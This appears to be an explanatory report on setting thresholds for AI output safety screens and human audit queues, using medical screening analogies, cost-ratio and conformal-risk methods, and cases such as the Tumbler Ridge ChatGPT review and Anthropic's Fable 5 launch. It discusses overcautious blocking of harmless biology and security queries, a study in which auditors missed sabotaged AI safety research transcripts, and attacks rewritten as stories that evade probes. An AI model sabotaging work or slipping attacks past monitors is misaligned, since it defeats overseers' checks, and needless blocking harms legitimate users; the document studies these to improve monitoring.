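
Auditors' verdicts often serve as the reference standard for classifiers, so the auditors' mistakes affect the classifiers' scores. Suppose a screen is perfect, but the auditors who check it recognise 90% of unsafe outputs and also call some safe ones unsafe. The screen will appear to miss every safe output that the auditors call unsafe. Its measured sensitivity therefore equals the auditors' precision (the share of outputs they call unsafe that really are unsafe), which falls as unsafe outputs become rarer.

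| Prevalence | Safe outputs that auditors call unsafe | Measured sensitivity of a perfect screen | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 99.9% |

On a balanced test set, the auditors' errors lower the screen's measured sensitivity by ten points. On traffic where 1% of outputs are unsafe, the same errors would give even a perfect screen a measured sensitivity of only 8%. Taking the majority verdict of three auditors, each wrong 10% of the time, would raise that to about 26% if their errors were independent. The psychiatrists' errors clearly weren't independent, so a larger panel may help less than this.

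Auditors' errors can also make a screen look more accurate than it is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the best and worst scores that a diagnostic model could get when the reference labels contain mistakes. For example, suppose a set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs, and the screen and the auditors each classify 90% of each type correctly. The screen's true sensitivity is 90%, but its measured sensitivity is 100% if the screen and the auditors make their mistakes on the same outputs, and 80% if they never err on the same output.

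Labelers still disagree when they are AI models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the labels that different language models gave to one safety dataset, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

### Clinicians who checked an AI judge

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) studied how often AI models give a definite diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information to support it. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged the answers. Three physicians then rated samples of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

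The judge called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the physicians, by majority, called 6.7% unsafe, or about eight answers. The judge's precision was 15%. Reporting the judge's figure as the rate of unsafe answers would overstate that rate more than sixfold. The judge might still be quite useful as a first stage, since the physicians would then read fewer than half of the answers.

The judge's usefulness depends on missing few unsafe answers, and how many it misses is uncertain. Afrasyab estimated its sensitivity on a separate sample of 72 answers, selected to include more unsafe ones without regard to the judge's verdicts. A majority of the physicians called six of these answers unsafe, and the judge flagged all six. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. The specificity was 55%, so a positive verdict had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2.

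A better model could have removed many of the false alarms before a person saw them. Afrasyab had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same answers, then gave the physicians a third sample weighted toward answers that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe. The physicians could assess 46 of these disputed answers and called all of them safe. But the answers that could have tested Sonnet's sensitivity included only one that the physicians called unsafe, so the study can't show how many unsafe answers Sonnet would have cleared.

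The physicians saw only the case and the answer, so they could add medical knowledge but no new facts about the patient. Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings of the third sample as unreliable because the physician had called 88% of the answers unsafe, compared with 6% in the first sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90.

Auditors can also struggle with long technical material. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged research transcripts and 31% of honest ones at one cut-off.

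### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this low-prevalence effect in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In a simulated baggage search, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

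Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. Rarity therefore moves people to a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an auditor's suspicion follows a bell curve for safe outputs and the same curve shifted up by 2.5 standard deviations for unsafe ones. If the auditor flags outputs above a threshold halfway between the two averages, they miss 11% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 11% of the safe ones. If the threshold rises by three quarters of a standard deviation, they miss 31% and wrongly flag 2%, even though they are no worse at telling the two apart.

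A first stage may therefore help auditors by giving them a queue with a higher share of unsafe outputs. In the previous section's example, the two stages together raised that share from one in 10,000 to about one in seven. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when the difference in prevalence was larger, which suggests that an auditor reading the final queue would miss a smaller share of the unsafe outputs than one reading unscreened traffic.

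This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used images and few tested a prevalence below 1%. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

The effect may even reverse for auditors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In other experiments, people who classified items one at a time without feedback sometimes widened a category as examples of it became rarer. Auditing text is arguably closer to this kind of classification than to searching a suitcase, and auditors seldom find out at once whether they were right. With few unsafe outputs to read, they might call borderline outputs unsafe. A queue with more true positives should reduce this drift as well.

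*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to counter the effect, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. People detected more rare targets only when they were given short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered known targets through the task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target that appeared most often among the known ones. Eye tracking showed that people had learned to look for the features of those targets but did not search more items. A developer who plants known unsafe outputs in the audit queue should therefore vary them, or the auditors may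 get better only at finding the planted kind.

### Fatigue and deference to the machine

Unsafe outputs are less rare in the queue, but auditing it still takes many hours, most of them spent on false alarms. A tired auditor may become worse at telling safe outputs from unsafe ones, and changing the threshold cannot correct that. To guard against uneven work, Bentley and colleagues limited each conversation to 20 turns or 4,000 words and gave each clinician 10 to 20 conversations at a time. A moderation team with a growing queue may not be able to set such limits.

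Auditors may also trust the machine too much. Each item in the queue comes with the machine's verdict, and confirming that verdict is often easier to defend than overruling it. Automatically confirming even a small share of verdicts would greatly weaken the audit, however carefully the auditor checked the rest, just as it would if a second model copied the first.

Hiding the machine's score would reduce this deference, but an auditor who knows that the queue contains only positives can still guess the verdict. Mixing in outputs that the machine cleared would make guessing harder, but it would also lower the share of unsafe outputs in the queue and lose some of the benefit of screening.

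### A randomised trial in breast screening

Breast screening offers randomised evidence that using a machine to set how much human attention each case gets can be useful. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain this because they lack experienced readers.

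A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each examination for cancer risk. Two radiologists read each examination with the highest score, and one read each of the others. The program also marked suspicious areas on some images.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload figures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The false alarm and precision figures below are calculated from the published counts.

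| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of a recall | 30% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
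| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result was within the trial's preset margin for showing that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse. The radiologists also did not seem to defer to the program in a harmful way, since false alarms should have risen if they had recalled women just because the program marked something.

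The trial doesn't show whether the gain came from the triage or from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. Its triage was also less drastic than the kind AI developers use. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas Anthropic's probe clears most exchanges with no further check. The researchers could also count missed cancers because a tumour eventually becomes apparent, but an unsafe output that nobody reads may never be discovered.

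### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, DW reported. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's earlier review of the killer's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but didn't contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

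The reviewers disagreed. According to a Wall Street Journal report that The Standard summarised, about a dozen employees debated the case. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

The automated screen had flagged the right account, and people had reviewed it. The outcome then depended on the threshold for calling the police. O'Leary's letter supports this reading, since OpenAI has loosened its criteria to include users who never mention a target, method or time, and would now refer the same account to the police. The reviewers also lacked evidence that might have mattered, because the killer had used a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

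This one case is not enough to show that the old threshold was wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the similar accounts its reviewers saw belonged to people who never hurt anyone, or whether a police visit in June would have prevented a shooting in February. According to Seekyoursounds, the company had said it avoids reporting users too readily because a police visit can distress them.

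OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Readers can't tell from this number alone how many threats the reviewers missed or how many harmless users they reported. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for more openness about such decisions rather than more reports to the police.

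British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its failure to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has tested the claims or imposed a duty to warn on an AI company. If a court imposes one, a miss will become more expensive for developers, giving them reason to refer more accounts on weaker evidence.

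## Setting the threshold from prevalence, costs and reviewer capacity

Moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms, so the right setting depends on how bad each error is and how common unsafe outputs are. If people do the second check, it also depends on how many outputs they have time to read.

### The cost-ratio rule

A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient has a disease still has to decide whether to treat. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea of a threshold for this decision in 1975. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to treat someone without the disease or fail to treat someone with it.

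The rule comes from comparing two averages. Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe, and give each of the four possible outcomes a value, as *The threshold model revisited* does for patients:

value of acting = p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

value of not acting = p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

U₁ and U₃ are the values of acting and not acting on an unsafe output, and U₂ and U₄ are the same for a safe one. The net loss from a miss, C_FN, is U₁ − U₃. The net loss from a false alarm, C_FP, is U₄ − U₂. Acting has the higher average value when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

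act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a mistaken block, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A developer who accepts that ratio should block an output with a 1 in 500 chance of being unsafe, even though 499 of every 500 such blocks would be mistakes. Medical thresholds also vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

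C_FN covers only the harm that acting would prevent. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks and seriously harms 1% of the people who take it. If a heart attack and a serious side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth giving only to people whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, if nine in ten blocked users would find the same instructions elsewhere, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold should be about ten times higher than if blocking prevented all of it.

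The rule also needs the actual probability that an output is unsafe, which a classifier's score often isn't. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and it gives an output a score of 99%. That score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If only one output in 10,000 is unsafe, the actual probability is about 1%.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applies this kind of costing to a monitor for a system that drafts replies to customers. A mistaken draft costs $50 if it reaches the customer, and a needless check by a senior agent costs $0.42, so a draft is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 0.8%. With mistakes in 2% of drafts, having no monitor costs $1,000 per 1,000 drafts and the best monitor costs $8.96, a saving of 99%. But having no monitor is a weak baseline, because 2% is already above the threshold and checking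 every draft would cost only about $412. If mistakes occurred in one draft in 10,000, checking nothing would be cheaper, at $5 per 1,000 drafts compared with $420 for checking everything. Munigety assumed the costs and measured the monitor's near-perfect accuracy on a small, old model completing sentences built from a template.

People seem to follow the rule only roughly. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (*How do physicians decide to treat*, 2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, cases of possible pulmonary embolism and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefits shrank relative to the harms, as the rule predicts. But a model that also included regret and intuition matched their choices better than one based on benefits and harms alone, even though the researchers had told them the correct threshold for the first version of each case. A company that wants its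 auditors to apply a particular cost ratio probably can't rely on stating it once.

### The best point on the ROC curve

The same rule picks out a point on the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few more cases to the positives. This is worthwhile as long as:

gain in sensitivity × prevalence × C_FN > rise in false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × C_FP

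The best point is where the two sides are equal. There, the slope of the curve is:

slope = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C_FP / C_FN)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives this formula from the cost-ratio rule. The slope is also the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold, so it measures how strong the evidence must be to make acting worthwhile.

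If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the slope is about 0.0005 for the Dutch stroke codes, where 67.5% of patients had had a stroke. A bedside result would justify skipping the scan only if it were about 2,000 times more common among mimics than among strokes. A negative CPSS/FAST result is less than twice as common among mimics, so nearly everyone should have a scan, whatever their result.

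If one AI output in 10,000 is unsafe, the same cost ratio gives a slope of about 10, so only evidence at least ten times as common among unsafe outputs as among safe ones justifies a flag. This threshold is higher than in the stroke example only because unsafe outputs are much rarer than strokes.

The slope falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. If a miss is 10,000 times worse than a false alarm, the slope is about 1, and any evidence that raises the probability of harm is enough to flag an output. If a miss is a million times worse, as it might be judged when the output helps someone build a weapon that could kill thousands, the slope is 0.01. An output should then go through only if there is strong evidence that it is safe, and the developer is in the same position as the stroke team. But the worst harms may also be the rarest. If only one output in 100 million gave that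 kind of help, the slope would rise to 100, and a flag would again need strong evidence.

### Why the first stage should have a lower threshold

The slope of 10 applies to the final verdict. A false alarm at the first stage does much less harm, because it leads only to a second look, so the first stage should escalate on weaker evidence.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended the original rule to cases where a further test is available. Their version sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

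To apply this to a screen, let c₂ be the cost of a second look, and let Se₂ and FP₂ be the second stage's sensitivity and false-positive rate on the cases it receives. A second look is better than letting the output through when:

p × Se₂ × C_FN > c₂ + (1 − p) × FP₂ × C_FP

The left side is the harm that the second look would prevent on average. The right side is the cost of looking plus the cost of any wrongful flags. Flagging at once is better than taking a second look when:

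p × (1 − Se₂) × C_FN + c₂ > (1 − p) × (1 − FP₂) × C_FP

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a second look by another model costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm, and the second stage has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Probability that the output is unsafe | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 45,000 | Let it through |
| 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 100 | Escalate |
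| Above about 1 in 100 | Flag at once |

Without a second stage, the threshold for flagging an output would be a 1 in 1,001 chance that it is unsafe. The threshold for escalating is about 45 times lower, below the average risk of 1 in 10,000. The upper threshold exists because the second stage misses a tenth of unsafe outputs. If an output starts with a 1% chance of being unsafe, a negative second result only reduces that to about 0.1%, which is still high enough to justify flagging it.

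Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade of this kind for Gemini. Whenever the first stage can identify outputs above the upper limit, it would be a mistake to use a single escalation threshold and let the second stage overrule the first.

A human audit costs far more than a model's check. If an audit costs as much as a wrongful block, it is never worth doing before the block, because it can prevent at most one wrongful block. It may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as deciding whether to close an account.

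These calculations treat the second stage as a test with a fixed sensitivity and specificity. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests produce a score, and that the best cut-off depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is. A second stage could likewise use a lower cut-off for outputs that the first stage scored highly, which would widen the range in which a second look is worthwhile.

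### Setting both thresholds together

The two thresholds affect each other. Lowering the first one sends the second stage more outputs and a different mix of them, which changes its error rates. A developer can deal with this by running both stages on the same labelled sample and trying every pair of thresholds. For each pair, the total cost is:

misses × C_FN + false alarms × C_FP + second looks × c₂

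The developer weights the sample so that unsafe outputs are as rare in it as in real traffic, then keeps the pair with the lowest total.

Kramár and colleagues did much the same under a computing budget. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the probe and plotted the compute each pair used against its error. For each language model they tried as a second stage, sending it more prompts beyond a certain point increased the overall error, so escalating too much can make a cascade worse even when compute is not a constraint. Presumably the probe already classified those extra prompts well.

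A budget may fall between two of the available pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues show that choosing randomly between the two, in the right proportions, gives the best result that threshold pairs can achieve. However, they suggest that a fixed rule may be safer against misuse, because an attacker could resend the same request until it got the more lenient pair.

### When reviewers can read only so many

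Some actions, such as closing an account, may need a person's approval. Reviewers' available hours then limit how many cases lead to action, however harmful the errors are.

The worked cascade in the section on two tests in series flagged 585 of a million outputs, about 85.5 of them unsafe. Suppose that these arrive in one day, that each audit takes five minutes, and that the reviewers have 25 hours between them, enough for 300 audits. The second stage's scores might divide the queue like this:

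| Second-stage score | Outputs | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Middle | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Low | 285 | 5.5 | 1.9% |

If reviewers audit 300 outputs at random, they will read about 44 of the unsafe ones, compared with 80 if they start with the highest scores. The best threshold under a fixed capacity is therefore the score of the last case reviewers have time for. That score rises if traffic doubles, so a fixed threshold would give reviewers either too many cases or too few as traffic changes.

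The value of more reviewer capacity depends on how many of the outputs just below the cut-off are unsafe. Another reviewer working eight hours could audit 96 of these outputs and would find about two unsafe ones. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, finding those two is worth as much as avoiding about 2,000 false alarms. The company can compare that benefit with a day's wages.

If the system blocks flagged outputs automatically and people only review the blocks, reviewers should instead start with the low-scoring outputs, because a review then helps mainly by releasing safe ones. But if reviewers wrongly clear a tenth of the unsafe outputs they read, even this can do more harm than good. Each review of a low-scoring output would release, on average, about 0.98 safe outputs and 0.0019 unsafe ones. If releasing an unsafe output is 1,000 times worse than blocking a safe one, the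 harm is nearly twice the benefit.

### Why accuracy and Youden's index are poor guides

Researchers often avoid stating how bad each type of error is by choosing the threshold that gives the best value of a standard measure. Accuracy, for example, counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This is misleading when positive cases are rare, and a screen that flags nothing would have higher accuracy than the cascade in the worked example.

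Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so its formula doesn't include prevalence. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising the index is nevertheless the same as minimising the weighted total of errors, with a miss counted as (1 − prevalence) / prevalence times as bad as a false alarm. In the Dutch stroke codes, that would make a missed stroke about half as bad as an unnecessary scan. With one unsafe output in 10,000, it would make a miss 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose these ratios, which differ only because stroke is common among stroke codes and unsafe outputs are rare.

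The index can therefore favour a poor test. On the rounded figures for the Dutch stroke scales, the LAPSS scores highest by a narrow margin, although it would have missed a quarter of the patients who went on to have treatment. Rousson and Zumbrunn found a similar problem in data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of heart disease within 30 years. They fitted a model to predict these deaths and chose its cut-off, about 31%, with Youden's index. The model was useful for someone whose own threshold was close to that cut-off, but as the threshold moved away in either direction, it soon became worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

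Smits doesn't reject the index altogether. When a disease is rare and a positive result only means a visit to the doctor, it is reasonable to weight misses much more heavily than false alarms. These conditions fit the first stage of a screen fairly well, but not a final verdict that blocks the user.

### Comparing screens when people disagree about costs

Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for comparing tests across a range of cost ratios in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For each threshold probability, it calculates a test's net benefit:

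net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here, w is the odds at the threshold probability, which equals C_FP / C_FN. The first term is the share of cases that are true positives, and the second subtracts the share that are false positives, weighted by w. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and on no one.

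Vickers and colleagues use the example of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous tumour. A second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one such tumour has a threshold of 10%, so w is 1/9. The second test's net benefit is then 0.03, equivalent to finding three tumours per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. But a doctor with a threshold of 2% should biopsy everyone, because the second test misses too many tumours.

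The same method can compare ways of using the two stages of the cascade in the worked example. The table shows which option has the highest net benefit for each range of cost ratios, assuming that the stages' errors are independent and ignoring running costs.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Best option | Misses per million outputs | False alarms per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
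| Less than 6 | Flag nothing | 100 | 0 |
| 6 to 2,100 | Flag if both stages are positive | 14.5 | 500 |
| 2,100 to 5,200 | Use only the second stage, on everything | 10 | 9,999 |
| 5,200 to 1.9 million | Flag if either stage is positive | 0.5 | 59,494 |
| More than 1.9 million | Flag everything | 0 | 999,900 |

Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 2,000 times worse would both choose the cascade, so they don't need to agree on the ratio. Someone who thinks it is 10,000 times worse would want a different system. At the bottom of the table, the developer would do better not to offer the service, at least on the subject concerned.

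These ranges depend on prevalence. If unsafe outputs were ten times rarer, every boundary would be about ten times higher.

### Certifying an error limit

Instead of a cost ratio, a developer can start from an error limit, such as allowing no more than 1% of safe outputs to raise an alarm. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses labelled examples, called calibration data, to find a threshold that keeps to such a limit.

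Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it for a monitor, known as CRC Monitor, that checks a model's output as it appears. At each step, a second model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below the threshold. A higher threshold therefore means more alarms. To set it, the researchers count the false alarms, k, that each candidate threshold would have raised on n safe calibration outputs. They choose the highest threshold for which:

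(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 safe examples and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold is allowed to flag at most nine of the examples. Adding one to the false-alarm count k allows for calibration data that happened to be easy. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of those sets, such as 10%, but it needs more data and usually catches fewer unsafe outputs.

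The method can limit misses instead if it uses unsafe examples rather than safe ones. It needs many of them, even if the monitor catches every one. The third column below uses a formula from *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026). The last column shows how many randomly chosen outputs people would have to read to find that many unsafe ones, if one in 10,000 is unsafe.

| Limit on misses | Unsafe examples needed, on-average guarantee | Unsafe examples needed, 90% confidence | Outputs to read for 90% confidence |
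|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 220,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 450,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 2.3 million |

The guarantee requires the calibration data and future traffic to be exchangeable, which roughly means that no one could tell them apart if they were shuffled together. Few companies would read 2.3 million outputs to calibrate one threshold, so they may use red-team examples instead, which don't meet this condition. Last month's traffic doesn't meet it either once users have discovered a new jailbreak. A certified limit on misses is therefore least trustworthy against people who are trying to get past the screen. A limit on false alarms is more believable because safe traffic changes less and is easy to collect.

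Even for false alarms, certifying a very low limit can take a lot of data, depending on the formula. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes a standard bound that adds a safety margin of √(log(2/δ) / 2n) to the measured error rate, where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Under this bound, certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05% with 90% confidence would take about six million safe examples, even if none of them raised a false alarm. The formula behind the table's third column would need only about 4,600.

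Schirmer and colleagues' monitors mostly kept to their false-alarm limits, but the share of harmful outputs they caught varied greatly. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 99.5% of one set of harmful outputs, where the scoring model had trained on similar material. On red-team conversations scored by Llama Guard, it caught 32%, while a more complex method using the same scores caught 54%. If the monitor's false-alarm rate on those conversations were the full 20%, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.6. A 20% limit is hundreds of times too high for a final verdict on ordinary traffic, but a monitor like this could escalate outputs to a stronger model, as Schirmer and colleagues suggest.

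An overall limit can also hide a much higher error rate in a particular group. Xiang and colleagues studied software that watches gallbladder surgery and confirms when the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. They set its threshold to keep wrong confirmations to 10% on average. In 39 test videos, two of the three experts judged the view inadequate and one accepted it. The software wrongly confirmed eight of these (21%). When the researchers also required the limit to hold for disputed videos, the software wrongly confirmed two of the 39, but the share of adequate views it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

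An output screen with the same weakness might wrongly block 1% of all safe outputs but 10% of those written for security researchers, whose work looks most like an attack. Certifying a limit on wrongful blocks for these researchers would require a separate set of calibration examples from them.

### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

All of these methods weigh a miss against a false alarm, and some people will object that no number of annoyed users adds up to a mass killing. Even in ordinary medicine, the harms can be hard to measure. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer who is considering preventive removal of both breasts. If a harm has never happened, we have no record from which to estimate its severity, and a large enough guess would justify blocking everything.

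A company can't avoid deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm because, as Smits puts it, a chosen cut-off is always optimal for some cost ratio. For example, a company that blocks an output only when its chance of being unsafe exceeds 1% is treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm. If the company doesn't state this ratio, it is harder for anyone to question.

This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show what the ratio should be. A choice between options may also imply only a range of ratios. For example, choosing the worked cascade over the other options in the table is consistent with any ratio from 6 to 2,100. The objection is therefore less serious in practice, since a company may only need to decide which side of a boundary its ratio is on.

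Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini shows that the weights given to misses and false alarms matter a lot and may be set informally. They first gave the miss rate a weight of 1 and the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50. This seemed to produce extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight on misses to 5. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a single miss would then count as much as about 100 false alarms, up from about 20. The table shows the change's effect on the kind of probe they selected.

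| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attack requests | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The weights also changed which classifier looked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts were the same with both weights, but it had the lowest overall error when misses had the higher weight and ranked eighth when they had the lower one. A probe that missed 92% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts ranked third with the lower weight.

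### Different thresholds for different harms

With a single threshold for all unsafe outputs, missing a recipe for nerve gas would count the same as missing an insult. A separate threshold for each kind of harm can reflect that harm's cost ratio and prevalence. The invented figures below show how the two interact.

| Kind of harm | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Prevalence | Probability at which to flag | Likelihood ratio needed |
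|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 200 |
| Help with malicious software | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Insults are the most common of the three, but flagging one requires the strongest evidence because missing one does little damage. If reviewers handle all three kinds in one queue, they should rank cases by probability multiplied by the harm a miss would do. On these figures, an output with a 1% chance of helping with a weapon ranks far above a near-certain insult.

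Some false alarms can also do more harm than others. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless security questions one twenty-fifth the weight of those on ordinary requests, because they considered an occasional wrong verdict on security questions acceptable. This is a reasonable way to protect most users, but it puts much of the burden on people who defend computer systems, and blocking their requests may make attacks easier.

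Separate thresholds also have drawbacks. False alarms add up across categories, so ten screens that each wrongly flag 0.05% of safe outputs could together flag up to 0.5%. Each category needs its own labelled examples, which are scarcest for the rarest and most serious harms.

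## What happens to a flagged output, and how fast

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. The threshold calculations treated that harm as fixed, but a developer can reduce it without changing the classifier by choosing a milder response. Stroke services benefit in the same way, because a false alarm at the bedside usually leads only to a scan.

### Four responses to a flag

| Response | What a harmless user loses | What a harmful user still gets |
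|---|---|---|
| Block the output | The answer | Nothing from this attempt |
| Answer with a weaker model | Some quality | Whatever help the weaker model gives |
| Hold the output until a person reads it | Minutes or hours | Nothing, if the reviewer is right |
| Deliver the output and audit it later | Some privacy | This answer, but perhaps not the next |

Anthropic calls the second response a fallback, and used it for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from outside tests. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't measure the loss exactly, but if the safeguards had blocked those tasks instead, none would have passed. On a set of graduate-level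 science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

A milder response justifies a lower threshold. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times worse than a wrongful block, and a fallback inconveniences a harmless user a fifth as much as a block but prevents only 90% of the harm. By the cost-ratio rule, a fallback is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 4,500. Above about 1 in 126, blocking is better, because the harm a fallback would fail to prevent outweighs the extra inconvenience of a block. A system could therefore use both responses, with a separate threshold for each.

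### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When one of these classifiers fired, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

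Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In August it said it had launched with "almost all biology queries blocked".

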